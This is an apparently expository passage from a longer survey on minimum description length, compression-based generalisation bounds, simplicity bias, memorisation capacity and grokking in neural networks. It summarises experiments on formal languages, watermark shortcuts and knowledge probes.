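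In a version of the bound by Avrim Blum and John Langford, the training and test items are drawn together and then split at random. The code may depend on anything fixed before the split, including the unlabeled inputs. Yang and colleagues use this version to turn their regret into an error bound, but their code must also specify which items went into the training set. This makes the bound useless for a network with no training errors. Suppose a hypothesis is right on exactly as many items as the training set holds and wrong on all the others. The chance that a random split puts every correct item in the training set is 1 divided by the number of possible splits. The bound does not rule out events of that probability, so the network could be wrong on every test item.

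*Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds for Large Language Models* (2023) reports the first limits on language models' error that are better than random guessing, for models with up to about 800 million parameters. These limits count each document as one independent data point. *Unlocking Tokens as Data Points for Generalization Bounds on Larger Language Models* (2024) explains that this gives too few data points, and that the compression needed to make up for it changes training so much that the models write poor text. It instead counts tokens, the short pieces of text that a model predicts, and gets useful limits for models with up to 70 billion parameters and a data set of 1.2 trillion tokens.

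Qiu and colleagues report the tightest limits so far for models with billions of parameters. Their limits tighten as models and data grow together, and are tighter than those based on 4-bit quantisation even if quantisation is assumed to cause no errors. But all these limits apply to average performance on text like the training text, and a thousand gerrymandered answers among a trillion tokens would not visibly change that average.

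### The growth test

Freeborn (2026), in *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems*, proposes a criterion based on how a system's description length scales, rather than on its total length. A memorising system's description grows with the size of the data set, while the description of a system that has found a regularity depends on the regularity's complexity. One can apply this criterion by training the same kind of network on larger and larger samples and measuring the description length each time.

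The growth test also depends on the choice of code. If the code writes out every weight in full, the network's description is equally long whether it has trained on a hundred outcomes or a million. The growth doesn't show because the code leaves room for everything the network might store. With a prequential code, the extra length per item is the loss on the next unseen item, so the growth test becomes a test of prediction. The extra length stays at one bit for a network that memorises coin tosses and falls toward zero for one that learns the rule.

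A description can grow slowly even when the learned rule is wrong. Freeborn notes that a system can compress its data with a shortcut, such as recognising an object by its usual background. In the running example, the descriptions of the wrong rule and the reversed rule both grow far more slowly than the lookup table.

Growth in description length does not prove memorisation either. Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026) explain in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* that the bits describing a model are counted once, while the bits needed to correct its errors grow with the data. A more complex model can therefore become worthwhile as data accumulate. In the running example, when the 60-bit rule replaces the 40-bit one, the description of the rule grows by 20 bits without any memorising. Real data may contain many such regularities, each becoming worth learning at a different amount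 of data. A list of arbitrary facts, such as birthdays, also has to grow with every entry.

### Epiplexity

Finzi and colleagues propose a measure, epiplexity, that separates learnable structure from randomness for a learner with limited computing power. It considers every program P that can give probabilities for the data X within a time limit T, and picks the one with the shortest expected two-part code:

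P* = the P that minimises |P| + E[log₂ 1/P(X)]

The epiplexity is the length of that program, |P*|. The second term, E[log₂ 1/P*(X)], is the time-bounded entropy, which measures the part of the data that still looks random to such a learner.

In one experiment, language models were trained to predict cellular automata, which are rows of on/off cells that update together by a fixed rule. The models saw a starting row of 64 cells and had to predict the row after 48 updates. They learned the first rule quickly, so entropy and epiplexity were both low. The second rule's results stayed unpredictable to the models throughout training, with high entropy and almost no epiplexity. The third rule's results had substantial amounts of both, and the loss kept falling slowly as training continued. All three rules have very short programs, so Kolmogorov complexity would hardly distinguish them.

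The definition averages over possible data sets, which discourages memorising the accidents of one sample. Storing 1,000 particular coin tosses makes a program 1,000 bits longer and doesn't help it predict the next 1,000. But if the same 1,000 birthdays recur in every sample, storing them can save more than the 8,500 bits they add to the program, and the birthdays then count as structure. High epiplexity therefore doesn't show that a network has found rules rather than stored facts. Finzi and colleagues expect epiplexity to rise with the size of the data set in most cases, because more data let a learner find finer patterns.

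In practice, epiplexity is estimated from a prequential or requential code for a trained network. The prequential estimate is usually several times larger than the requential one, but the two tend to rank data sets similarly.

### When the network has already seen the test

Prequential scoring assumes that each item is new to the network when the network predicts it. It also leaves out the bits needed to describe the starting network, which the sender and receiver share. This omission is reasonable for random weights, which a short seed can reproduce, but a pretrained language model may already contain the answers.

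Suppose a model memorized the 1,000 outcomes during pretraining. It predicts each one almost perfectly from the start of the test, so the prequential length is close to zero. A model that has already learned the 60-bit rule gets the same score, and so does one that has memorized 1,000 coin tosses, because the prequential length excludes the bits a model absorbed during pretraining.

Donoway and colleagues designed their measure to study the further training of pretrained models, so it also leaves the starting network out of the description length. If the coin tosses were in the pretraining data and the comparison items were not, the measure would give 0 − 1,000 = −1,000 bits. A length can't be negative, so the error would at least be visible. If the comparison items were in the pretraining data as well, the measure would give zero, with no sign of a problem. A valid score requires either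 a starting network that was not trained on the items or a description length that includes the information stored during pretraining.

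## Experiments on which of several fitting solutions a network keeps

Measuring a trained network's description length does not explain why training produced that network rather than another that fits the data equally well. If training favours short descriptions, it should learn a regularity rather than a gerrymandered fit whenever the network can represent both and the data are plentiful. Researchers have tested this prediction both with an explicit penalty on description length and with ordinary training, which has none.

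### Penalising description length

Abudy and colleagues worked with formal languages, which are sets of strings that obey an exact rule. One, aⁿbⁿ, contains every string with some number of a's followed by the same number of b's, such as "aaabbb". A network reads each string one symbol at a time and gives probabilities for the next symbol, so it has to count to get every string right. Another, Dyck-2, consists of strings of correctly nested round and square brackets, so a network has to remember which brackets are still open and in what order.

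For each language, they had a small recurrent network (one that carries information forward from symbol to symbol) that gives exactly the right probabilities. They put this correct network into a population of random ones and ran a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly alters the structure and weights of networks at random and keeps those with better scores. The score was the number of bits needed for 500 training strings, plus one of these penalties:

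- MDL adds the length of the network's description, |H|.
- L1 adds c × Σ|w|, the sum of the sizes of the weights times a constant.
- L2 adds c × Σw², the sum of their squares times a constant.
- The last version adds nothing, but limits |H| to about three times that of the correct network.

The correct network already gives the true probabilities, so a network can fit the training strings better only by fitting chance features of that sample. The last column of the table shows how far each network's score exceeds the best possible score on all strings up to a set length, weighted by their probability.

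| Language and penalty | Bits for the network | Bits for the training strings | Total | Excess on test strings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| aⁿbⁿ, correct network | 139 | 1,532 | 1,671 | 0% |
| aⁿbⁿ, MDL | 139 | 1,529 | 1,668 | 0.1% |
| aⁿbⁿ, L1 | 460 | 1,498 | 1,958 | 0.2% |
| aⁿbⁿ, L2 | 600 | 1,515 | 2,115 | 11.4% |
| aⁿbⁿ, no penalty | 430 | 1,488 | 1,918 | 13.0% |
| Dyck-2, correct network | 579 | 2,122 | 2,701 | 0% |
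| Dyck-2, MDL | 327 | 2,130 | 2,457 | 2.0% |
| Dyck-2, L1 | 1,629 | 2,010 | 3,639 | 16.1% |
| Dyck-2, L2 | 2,248 | 1,997 | 4,245 | 21.3% |
| Dyck-2, no penalty | 1,757 | 1,993 | 3,750 | 12.5% |

For aⁿbⁿ, the search without a penalty found a network that encodes the training strings in 44 fewer bits than the correct network but takes 291 more bits to describe. Its total is therefore 247 bits longer, so the correct network scores better under MDL. Without the penalty, the search considers only fit to the training strings, so it keeps the other network, which is 13% worse on the test strings.

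The exact figure of 13% means little because it depends on how Abudy and colleagues handled zero probabilities. This network gave some correct symbols a probability of zero, which would make its test score infinite, so they replaced each zero with 10^-10. Each such symbol then adds 33 bits to the score, and a smaller replacement would have made the score worse. The network is certainly wrong, though, since it rules out strings that belong to the language.

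The damage to aⁿbⁿ also came mostly from changes to the network's structure. In a second experiment, the genetic algorithm could alter only the weights, and the excess without a penalty was 0.2%. For Dyck-2, the penalty still mattered with a fixed structure. The excess was 19.5% without a penalty, 11.2% with L2 and 2.8% with L1, while MDL shortened the network to 490 bits with no excess.

MDL did not always keep a correct solution when the network's structure could change. For Dyck-2, it replaced the correct 579-bit network with a 327-bit one that does 2% worse on the test strings. Abudy and colleagues treat a test score worse than the optimum as a sign of a flawed solution. The MDL network for a small fragment of English was also 2% worse, and it gave zero probability to a correct symbol.

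The theory predicts mistakes like these when data are scarce. In the running example, the prior favoured the wrong 40-bit rule when only 100 outcomes were known. The shorter Dyck-2 network takes 252 fewer bits to describe than the correct one, but about 0.05 more bits to encode each test string. At that rate, it would take roughly 5,000 strings, ten times as many as the training set contained, to offset the correct network's longer description.

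Lan, Geyer and colleagues (2021), in *Minimum Description Length Recurrent Neural Networks*, had earlier run a similar search without putting a correct network in the starting population. With 500 training strings, the search found small networks for aⁿbⁿ and several related languages, and they proved that these networks are correct for strings of any length. The search did less well with 100 strings, where the network for Dyck-1, a language with one kind of bracket, avoided illegal symbols at only 70% of steps, compared with 100% when trained on 500. They also warn that MDL can overfit. For one language, the network with the best MDL score on the training data was 97.6% accurate on new strings, although another run had found a perfect network.

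Neither set of experiments provides much evidence about large models. The networks were tiny, and Abudy and colleagues used a single random seed for the search.

### Why small weights are not always simple

L1 and L2 penalise a weight for its size, whereas MDL penalises it for the number of bits needed to encode it. Abudy and colleagues encode each weight as a fraction, using one bit for the sign and 2d + 1 bits each for the numerator and denominator, where d is the number's length in binary digits. The weight 0.1 is 1/10 and takes 13 bits. The weight 0.02234 is 1,117/50,000 and takes 57 bits, but L1 penalises it less than a quarter as much as 0.1, and L2 about a twentieth as much.

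A small weight can therefore hold a lot of information. Lan, Chemla and Katzir (2024), in *Bridging the Empirical-Theoretical Gap in Neural Network Formal Language Learning*, give an extreme example, a formula that packs a list of yes/no values v₁, v₂, ... into one number below 1:

Σ (2vᵢ + 1) / 4ⁱ

If the base-4 digit 3 stands for yes and 1 for no, the list "yes, no, yes" becomes 3/4 + 1/16 + 3/64, or about 0.86, and the number's base-4 digits give back the list. A single weight encoded this way could hold all 1,000 outcomes of the running example. L1 and L2 would penalise it less than a weight of 1, while MDL would add about 8,000 bits.

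Lan and colleagues concede that gradient-based training would most likely not reach such weights. The 16-bit format common in practice could not store them either. But 63 weights in that format can together store 1,000 outcomes, and each weight can still be small.

Conversely, an L2 penalty can count heavily against a correct solution that needs large weights. Lan and colleagues hand-built an LSTM, a standard recurrent network with a memory cell, that recognises aⁿbⁿ for every n. Many of its weights are 127, which is large enough to switch parts of the network fully on or off. Each of these adds 127², or 16,129, to the sum of squared weights, but takes only 19 bits to write as a fraction.

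They compared the correct network with the best of 3,360 trained LSTMs, which was trained on strings up to n = 21 and was correct up to n = 72. Both fit the training data about equally well. With c = 0.1, the L2 loss was about 37,000 near the correct network and 42 near the trained one, so L2 strongly favoured the trained network even though it fails on longer strings. MDL favoured the correct network, with a total of about 3,900 compared with 5,900 for the trained one.

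Lan and colleagues also plotted the losses in a random two-dimensional slice of weight settings around the correct network. The correct network had the lowest MDL loss in that slice. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because a random step away from round numbers turns almost every weight into a longer fraction, which MDL penalizes. A wrong network with round weights would probably look like a minimum too.

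### Whether training finds the short solution

A genetic algorithm can use any score, but gradient descent, the standard way to train networks, needs one that changes smoothly with the weights. The MDL score is not differentiable, because a tiny change to a weight can lengthen the fraction that encodes it from a few bits to dozens. Abudy and colleagues therefore left MDL out of their gradient-descent experiment, which started from correct networks and compared only L1, L2 and no penalty.

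All three versions drifted away from the correct solution, though not far. For aⁿbⁿ, the excess on test strings rose from 0.1% to 0.2% without a penalty, 0.3% with L2 and 0.5% with L1. For Dyck-1, it rose from 0.8% to 1.0%, 4.4% and 5.0% respectively. So the usual penalties did more harm than no penalty, but the experiment cannot show whether MDL would have done better in ordinary training. The weights of the unpenalised aⁿbⁿ network grew from 274 to 5,524 bits, although the network's behaviour barely changed. They grew because this code uses bits for every digit of a weight, whether or not the digit affects that behaviour.

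Shaw and colleagues looked for a description-length score that gradient descent can use. They proved that Transformers have two-part codes whose shortest total length, as the network's limits on time and memory grow, comes within a constant of the best that any two-part code can achieve. As with the invariance theorem, the constant may be large compared with the differences in length that matter for a small data set. They also constructed a differentiable version, which describes the weights imprecisely, as the variational code does, and uses a prior with several peaks that many weights share. Weights that cluster around a few values then take few bits.

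One experiment tested the differentiable score by training Transformers to predict whether a string of 0s and 1s contains an odd number of 1s. The 100,000 training strings had up to 20 digits, and the test strings had 21 to 40.

| Starting weights | Score used in training | Bits for the network | Bits for the training labels | Accuracy on longer strings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | Loss only | Not measured | 25 | 56.4% |
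| Random | Loss and description length | 2,800,000 | 240 | 60.4% |
| Set by hand | Loss and description length | 870 | 0 | 100% |

All three networks classify the training strings perfectly. Listing the labels would take about 100,000 bits, so the 870-bit network compresses them. The penalised network that started from random weights has a description 28 times as long as the labels, so under this code it fits them without compressing them. It does little better than guessing on longer strings.

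The score ranks the two penalised networks correctly, so the failure is in the search. Replacing Adam, the optimiser used in these runs, with plain stochastic gradient descent did not help. The resulting network took 2.4 million bits to encode, fitted the training labels far worse and got 49.6% of the longer strings right. In a smaller test on a two-layer network, the learned prior collapsed into a single broad peak, whereas weights set by hand formed several narrow ones. Shaw and colleagues suspect this collapse is part of the problem and suggest trying other optimisation methods or other codes.

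### The preference for simple functions in ordinary training

Most networks train without any description-length penalty and often predict well anyway. One explanation is that the architecture itself favours simple functions. Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025), in *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor*, measure this preference by drawing a network's weights at random, before any training, and recording which function the network computes:

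P(f) = the share of random weight settings that compute f

The experiment used functions that take seven yes/no inputs and return one yes/no answer. There are 128 possible inputs and therefore 2^128 such functions. Each function's complexity, K(f), was estimated by compressing its list of 128 answers with a Lempel–Ziv method, which looks for repeated patterns. In 100 million random draws, simple functions came up far more often than complex ones, and a function's probability fell roughly as 2^-K(f), much like a simplicity prior.

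The rate at which a function's probability falls with its complexity matters because the number of functions roughly doubles with each extra bit of complexity. If each function's probability halves with each bit, the two effects cancel, and the network is about equally likely to compute a function at each level of complexity. If the probability falls as 2^-0.9K, where K is the complexity in bits, functions that are 100 bits more complex are each 2^90 times less likely, but there are about 2^100 times as many of them, so as a group they are about 1,000 times more likely.

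Mingard and colleagues weakened some networks' preference for simple functions by drawing the starting weights from a wider range. They trained networks with the strong and weak preferences on 64 of the 128 inputs and tested them on the rest. About 2 × 10^19 functions fit any such training set, and a learner that picked one at random would get half the test answers wrong on average. Networks with the strong preference did much better than that when the target function was simple. Those with the weak preference made many more errors on simple targets, because although the simplest functions were still about 10^25 times more likely than the average function, this was not enough to outweigh the number of complex ones. Neither kind of network did well on complex targets.

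A preference for simplicity can also be too strong. The function that the strongly biased networks learned most often was typically simpler than the target. It fitted all 64 training answers but got some of the others wrong, much as the 40-bit rule can fit a short record in the running example.

These probabilities come from random weights, while training uses gradient descent. Mingard and colleagues found that random sampling and training agree closely for small networks. They multiplied P(f) by an estimate of how well functions of each complexity fit the data, and the result predicted the complexity of the functions found by training. They acknowledge that training may add other biases, especially in large language models.

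### Why volume is not description length

This explanation depends on how much of the space of possible weights computes each function. If a function needs exact values for only a few weights, the others can vary freely, and many settings compute it. Training from a random starting point is then more likely to reach one of those settings.

By Leonid Levin's coding theorem, any computable distribution P satisfies

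K(f) ≤ −log₂ P(f) + K(P), up to a constant

A short program can describe how to draw the weights and run the network, so K(P) is small. Any function that fills a large share of the weight space must therefore have a short description. But a function with a short description may still fill almost none of the space. The odd-or-even task may be an example. An 870-bit solution exists, but training from random weights did not find it, either because few weight settings compute it or because the optimiser could not reach them.

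Singular learning theory, which the mathematician Sumio Watanabe developed, makes the objection more precise. Let V(ε) be the share of weight settings whose average loss is within ε of the best achievable. For small ε, and ignoring a slowly varying factor, V(ε) shrinks as

V(ε) ∝ ε^λ

The exponent λ is the learning coefficient. When two regions of weight space fit n data items equally well, Bayesian inference favours the one with the smaller λ ln n. In an ordinary statistical model, λ is half the number of parameters, but in a neural network it can be much smaller because many weights can change without affecting the output. This helps explain why a huge network can behave like a small model. But λ measures how freely the weights can vary around a solution, not the length of the shortest program that computes the function.

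Suppose a network multiplies its input by a × b, where the weights a and b are drawn uniformly between −1 and 1. The chance that a × b is within 0.01 of zero is about 5.6%, because only one of the weights has to be small. The chance that it is within 0.01 of one half is about 0.7%. If the network instead has a single weight c, drawn from the same range, both chances are 1%. "Multiply by zero" and "multiply by one half" have the same descriptions in both networks, but zero is more likely than one half only in the first.

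In the experiment with wider starting weights, the network's preference among functions changed, although the architecture could compute the same functions and their complexities were the same. That preference is still a prior fixed before the data, so it can count against gerrymandered fits. But it favours functions that are easy to represent with that architecture and those starting weights, and this ease need not match simplicity in any code a person would choose.

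### Random labels

A preference for simple functions also does not stop a network from memorising. In 2016, Chiyuan Zhang and colleagues showed that standard image-recognition networks could fit randomly assigned training labels. Mingard and colleagues corrupted 25% or 50% of the labels on 1,000 images of digits, and their networks still reached 100% accuracy on the training set.

Bayes' rule explains why. Training to zero error excludes every function that misses even one label. The preference for simplicity then applies only to the remaining functions, which are all complex when the labels are random. A two-part code could instead use a simple rule and list the errors separately. In the running example with a 2% recording error, a simplicity prior keeps the 60-bit rule without fitting the errors, but training to zero error forces the network to reproduce them.

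### How the choice changes with more data

Even when training does not demand a perfect fit, the amount of data affects which solution has the shortest total description. Marty and colleagues turn this into a prediction that they can test on trained networks. For a candidate model p and N training items, the expected total is

total(p, N) = L(p) + N × (average bits per label under p)

L(p) is the model's description length. When a simple model and a complex one compete, the complex model has the shorter total once

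N > (extra bits to describe it) / (bits it saves per item)

Suppose using a second feature adds 2,000 bits to the model's description and saves 0.1 bit per item. After 10,000 items it has saved 1,000 bits, so the simple model still has the shorter total description. The totals are equal at 20,000 items, and by 50,000 the complex model's is 3,000 bits shorter.

For their experiments, Marty and colleagues used handwritten digits, and the task was to say whether each digit was at least 5. Every image could carry three clues:

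- **Shape.** The digit itself determines the answer, except where the experimenters flipped some labels at random.
- **Colour.** Each image belongs to one of two groups. In one group, low digits are green and high digits are red, and in the other the colours are reversed.
- **Watermark.** The last column of 32 pixels holds a random pattern from a bank that belongs to the image's group. The pattern reveals the group, and the group and colour together reveal the label.

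The first setup tested whether simplicity favours a shortcut. Three-quarters of the images were in one group, so colour alone gave the right answer 75% of the time. The setup had no flipped labels or watermarks. Colour is easy to learn but leaves about 0.81 bits of uncertainty per label, while shape can in principle remove all of it, so the formula predicts that a network will use colour when data are scarce and shape when data are plentiful.

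The second setup tested whether a network would memorise a complicated clue. The groups were equal in size, so colour alone was useless. The experimenters flipped 15% of the labels, which limited shape to 85% accuracy. Watermark and colour together could reach 100%, since the colour followed the flipped label, but using them meant learning 50 arbitrary patterns for each group. A network is predicted to use shape at first and switch to the watermarks when it has enough data.

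To measure L(p) for each clue, Marty and colleagues shuffled the other clues so that they carried no information, then trained new networks on samples of increasing size. They calculated L(p) as the prequential code length minus the final network's loss. They also included partly trained versions of each model, such as one that recognises only rough shapes. From these results, they calculated which clue should give the shortest total code length at each sample size.

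They then trained ordinary networks, with two hidden layers of 256 units, on the original images. To see which clue a network relied on, they shuffled one clue at a time in the test images and recorded how far accuracy fell. The switch happened at the sample size where another clue began to matter more. (In grokking, by contrast, a network's behaviour changes late in training on a fixed data set.)

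The networks switched in the predicted order in both setups, from colour to shape and from shape to watermark, though more gradually than the calculation implies. Near a switch, they used both clues. Across all settings tested, the predicted and measured switching points correlated at 0.976. The networks switched to shape earlier when colour was less reliable, and switched from shape to watermark later when the bank of watermarks was larger.

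The test is less independent than that correlation suggests. L(p) measures how much data a network needs to learn a clue in isolation, and the experiment measures how much data the same kind of network needs before it relies on that clue in a mixture. The result supports a trade-off between ease of learning and accuracy, but does not show that networks minimise description length in an independently chosen code. Marty and colleagues also used only small networks and simple images, because the prequential code requires so many training runs.

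### False shortcuts and memorised cues

In the first setup, the preference for simplicity leads to the wrong answer. The network relies on colour because colour is easy to describe and often right, and it fails when the colours change. The colour rule contains no list of exceptions, so a penalty on patching would not detect the problem. More data solves the problem in this setup because shape predicts the training labels better than colour does.

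In the second setup, more data leads a simplicity prior to favour the solution that contains a memorised list of arbitrary patterns. A code that lists the 50 patterns in one bank takes 1,600 bits. Predicting labels from shape leaves about 0.61 bits of uncertainty per label, while the watermark method leaves none. If we ignore the rest of both descriptions, the list saves more bits than it takes after about 2,600 images.

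Unlike the lookup table in the running example, which grew with every outcome, this list stays the same length while its savings grow, because the same 100 patterns keep recurring. It also predicts new images correctly as long as they carry the same watermarks. Testing on held-out images from the same two groups would therefore favour the memorised patterns over shape, and the weakness would appear only with images that carry new patterns.

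Marty and colleagues conclude that there can be an intermediate amount of training data at which a network relies on the cue that still works when conditions change. With too little data it relies on a shortcut, and with too much it relies on a cue that works only in the training environments. They suggest that limiting the training data could sometimes help, but choosing the limit requires knowing which cue will keep working.

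They also suggest that pretraining moves these switching points, because a pretrained network already holds some structure it would otherwise have to learn. The network can therefore start using a complex but reliable feature with less data. The same reasoning applies to a memorised cue. If the network's weights already held the patterns, and using them added 200 bits instead of 2,000, a saving of 0.1 bit per item would offset the added bits after 2,000 items instead of 20,000.

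## Experiments on storing facts and learning rules in the same network

In the calculations for the watermark experiment, every bit of a stored pattern adds to a network's description length. Ordinary training has no such penalty, but a network has a fixed number of weights. If those weights can hold only a limited amount of arbitrary data, storing one list leaves less room for others. A full network that replaced a table of outcomes with a short rule could then use the freed space to store something else. A network with plenty of spare room would not fit its training data any better by making the same change.

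### How much a network can store

Ordinary text mixes regularities with arbitrary details, so good predictions don't reveal how much a model has stored. Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, therefore trained small language models on random data. Each sequence had 64 tokens drawn from a vocabulary of 2,048. A random token from this vocabulary takes log₂ 2,048 = 11 bits, so a sequence takes 704 bits, and no rule can shorten it. For N sequences,

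bits stored = 704 × N − bits needed to encode the sequences with the trained model

A model that has learned nothing scores zero, and one that predicts every token with certainty scores 704 × N. As N grew, the number of bits stored rose and then leveled off. Morris and colleagues took this maximum as the model's capacity.

Capacity rose roughly in proportion to the number of parameters, at about 3.6 bits per parameter. With 16-bit weights, individual architectures ranged from 2.9 to 3.9 bits per parameter. Switching to 32-bit weights raised the average only from 3.51 to 3.83, so most of the extra bits stored no data. All these figures are lower bounds, because training may not find the best way to store the data.

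At 3.6 bits per parameter, a model with 1.5 billion parameters would hold 5.4 billion bits, or 675 MB. This figure is an extrapolation, because Morris and colleagues trained models with 500,000 to 1.5 billion parameters but measured capacity only on those with up to about 20 million. They used the largest models to test a formula for how reliably someone can tell whether a text was in the training data.

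If the extrapolation is right, the 1,000 outcomes of the running example would take up less than one five-millionth of the larger model's capacity. Learning the 60-bit rule instead would free 940 bits, a negligible amount. But the full training data can far exceed a model's capacity. Morris and colleagues mention a model with 8 billion parameters and about 7 TB of training text. Its capacity would be about 3.6 GB, or one two-thousandth of the size of the text, so it could not store all the text word for word.

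On real text, Morris and colleagues separate what a model stores about particular passages from what it has learned about language in general. They compare the model with a reference model trained on much more text. If a passage takes 200 bits to encode with the reference model and 150 with the model under test, the 50-bit difference counts as "unintended memorization". The answer to a sum that any competent model could calculate would not count, even if the sum was in the training data.

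As the amount of text grew, this kind of memorisation rose until the model was full and then fell. Predictions on new text began to improve at about the same point. Morris and colleagues suggest that a model that can't store each item separately has to share information between items. More text would also improve predictions for other reasons, so the main evidence for this explanation is that the improvement starts when the data exceed the model's capacity. With random data, memorisation stayed at its maximum because there were no general patterns to learn instead.

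Other estimates of capacity are lower. Using synthetic facts, Zeyuan Allen-Zhu and Yuanzhi Li estimated in 2024 that language models can store about 2 bits per parameter. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (Song and Ye, 2026) adapted the method of Morris and colleagues to small Transformers and found about 0.785 bits per parameter.

Part of the gap probably comes from what each test counts. Morris and colleagues count all 64 tokens in a sequence. Song and Ye's networks read four tokens and are scored on a single random label, worth about 7 bits. These networks must use some of their weights to distinguish thousands of very similar inputs, which adds nothing to the score. The synthetic-fact estimate also relied on quantisation, a different way of measuring what the weights hold. Because the networks and training schedules differ too, it is hard to say how much each factor contributes. At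 0.785 bits per parameter, the 1.5-billion-parameter model would hold about 147 MB rather than 675 MB.

### Rare facts in deployed models

Nobody can retrain the largest commercial models on random data to measure their capacity, so Li (2026), in *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, asks them 1,400 factual questions in seven tiers of obscurity. Some ask what year a little-known institution was founded. Others ask for a computer scientist's subfield and one real paper, system, co-author or employer. Li left out questions that a model could answer by calculation. A founding year takes about 9 bits to store, even if the model already knows that it lies between 1500 and 2025.

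Li found that accuracy rose roughly linearly with the logarithm of the number of parameters (R² = 0.91) across 93 models of known size, from 135 million to 1.6 trillion parameters. When Li left out each model in turn and estimated its size from the others, 72% of the estimates were within a factor of two of the true size. The 90% prediction interval for a model of unknown size extends about a factor of three in either direction.

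In mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their weights for each token, the total number of weights predicted accuracy better than the number in use (R² of 0.67 against 0.41). Unused weights holding facts about other subjects would explain this. Newer models also did no better than older ones of the same size, whereas earlier research had found that small models catch up with larger ones on reasoning benchmarks within a few years. This difference would fit if reasoning relies on procedures that researchers can make more compact, while founding years have no shorter description.

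The size estimates rest on the assumptions that the facts are nearly incompressible, that models store between 2 and 4 bits per parameter, and that a model gives the answer whenever it has stored the fact. Safety training can make models refuse to answer, which lowers their scores. Even at 9 bits each, 1,400 facts total only 12,600 bits, which about 3,500 parameters could hold. The questions therefore sample a tiny part of what a model has stored, and the estimates depend on the fitted curve rather than on a count of bits.

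Li also dropped any question that a more capable reference model got wrong and a less capable one got right. This removes ambiguous questions, but it also builds some of the relationship with model size into the test. Larger models may also know more obscure facts because they learn faster from a few mentions, not only because they have more space. The results are consistent with space for rare facts being scarce even in very large models, but they don't show whether those models also use space to store individual cases that a rule would cover.

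### Room to memorise and time to memorise

If limited capacity pushes networks towards learning rules, a small network might learn a rule that a larger one misses. *Too Big to Think* (Barron and White, 2025) tested this with very small Transformers. One task was to add and subtract single digits, with the four problems that combine 5 and 7 withheld from training. The other was to recall 50 capital cities. Barron and White trained networks on each task separately and then on both together, and tested them on each withheld problem ten times.

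| Parameters | Withheld problems, arithmetic only | Capitals, facts only | Withheld problems, both tasks | Capitals, both tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| About 1,500–2,100 | 40 of 40 | 8.2% | 0 of 40 | 2.0% |
| About 5,300–6,600 | 0 of 40 | 100% | 0 of 40 | 87.6% |
| About 20,000–23,000 | 0 of 40 | 100% | 0 of 40 | 100% |
| About 10.6 million | 0 of 40 | 100% | 0 of 40 | 100% |

Barron and White conclude that limited capacity favours learning rules and that larger networks tend to memorise. But the 40 attempts cover only four different problems. The smallest network also got 0% of additions and 4.75% of subtractions right when the numbers went up to 19, so it had not learned arithmetic in general.

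The smallest network probably also had room for a table. The arithmetic data contain 196 problems with 19 possible answers for each operation, so a plain list of answers takes about 830 bits. Even at 0.785 bits per parameter, 1,460 parameters would hold about 1,150 bits, if that figure applies to a network so small. When Barron and White added the capitals, the network had less room to spare, but this lowered its accuracy on addition to 31% and did not make it find the rule.

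Experiments on grokking suggest that speed matters as well as space. Grokking is a late change from memorising to generalising, in which a network answers its training examples almost perfectly but does badly on new ones for a long time, then begins to get the new ones right too. Alethea Power and colleagues reported it in 2022 in small Transformers trained on modular arithmetic, in which numbers wrap around after reaching a fixed limit, like hours on a clock.

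In 2023 Vikrant Varma and colleagues explained grokking as a competition between two sets of weights. One memorises the training examples and forms quickly, while the other computes the general solution and forms slowly but needs less total weight to produce an equally confident answer. Weight decay keeps shrinking the weights during training, much as an L2 penalty does. If, for example, the memorised solution needs squared weights adding up to 100 and the general one needs 40 for the same outputs, moving from the first to the second lowers the penalty by 60% without raising the loss. Weight decay favours a rule only when the rule has the smaller weights, and Lan and colleagues' correct network for aⁿbⁿ had much larger weights than a flawed one.

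Song and Ye asked how large a network must be for grokking to occur. Their networks learned division modulo a prime number p. For p = 113 there are 12,656 problems, and the training set contained half of them. Storing random labels for that many problems would take about 43,000 bits, so at a capacity of 0.785 bits per parameter, a network needs about 55,000 parameters to memorise the training set. Networks well above that size still generalised immediately, without memorising first, so the capacity to memorise was not enough for grokking to occur.

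To explain this, Song and Ye measured two times for each network size:

- The memorisation time is the number of passes through the data (epochs) needed to learn an equally large set of random labels.
- The generalisation time is the number of epochs needed to reach 99% accuracy on division problems outside the training set.

The memorisation time depended mainly on the fraction f of the network's capacity that the labels would fill. A fitted curve gives

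memorisation time ≈ 12 × e^(11.1 f) epochs

Memorising the labels takes about 3,100 epochs if they would fill half the network's capacity, and about 37 if they would fill a tenth. Larger networks also generalise faster, but the improvement is less steep. A network with barely enough room for the table therefore finds the rule first, while a much larger one memorises first and groks later.

Across ten primes, the predicted network size, at which the two times were equal, correlated at 0.988 with the size at which grokking began in all ten training runs. Grokking typically began at a size about 32% below the predicted one. The fitted curves also implied that no network would grok consistently for primes above about 168. A few networks did at 173, 181 and 191, but none of the sizes tested did at 193, 197 or 199.

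These networks had only two layers, and the predictions need recalibrating for each training method. Tests with different depths and starting weights were inconclusive. Song and Ye acknowledge that the measured generalisation time may include some time spent memorising. Even so, the experiments show that limited capacity can affect learning before the network is full, because a nearly full network memorises slowly.

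### When memorising fits the training data better

In grokking, the rule and the memorised table fit the training data equally well, so a network that has memorised the table can still switch to the rule without losing accuracy on that data. When memorising gives a lower loss, the order can reverse, with the network learning the rule first and memorising later. Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues studied three tasks of this kind in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* (2025): drawing balls from urns, linear regression and classification.

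In the urn task, a Transformer sees the colours of balls drawn from one urn and predicts the next. All the training sequences come from D urns, whose proportions the experimenters chose at random. The network could use one of two strategies:

- The memorising predictor stores the proportions of all D urns, works out which of them the draws probably came from, and predicts accordingly.
- The generalising predictor counts the colours drawn so far. With eight colours and 4 red balls in 10 draws, it gives red a probability of (4 + 1)/(10 + 8), or about 28%.

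Memorising works better than counting on the training urns, because a few draws can identify the urn, but not on a new urn. With an intermediate number of urns, the networks behaved like the generalising predictor early in training and later shifted towards the memorising one. The shift took longer when there were more urns.

Wurgaft and colleagues predict the balance between the two from loss and complexity:

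log odds of memorising over generalising = γ N^(1−α) ΔL − ln 2 × (K_M^β − K_G^β)

N is the amount of training, and ΔL is how much lower the memorising predictor's average loss is on the training tasks. K_M and K_G are the description lengths of the two predictors, estimated by compressing their code and data. K_M grows with the number of urns. The constants α, β and γ come from fitting the formula to the networks' predictions. If α were 0 and β and γ were 1, the formula would be the usual Bayesian comparison under a simplicity prior.

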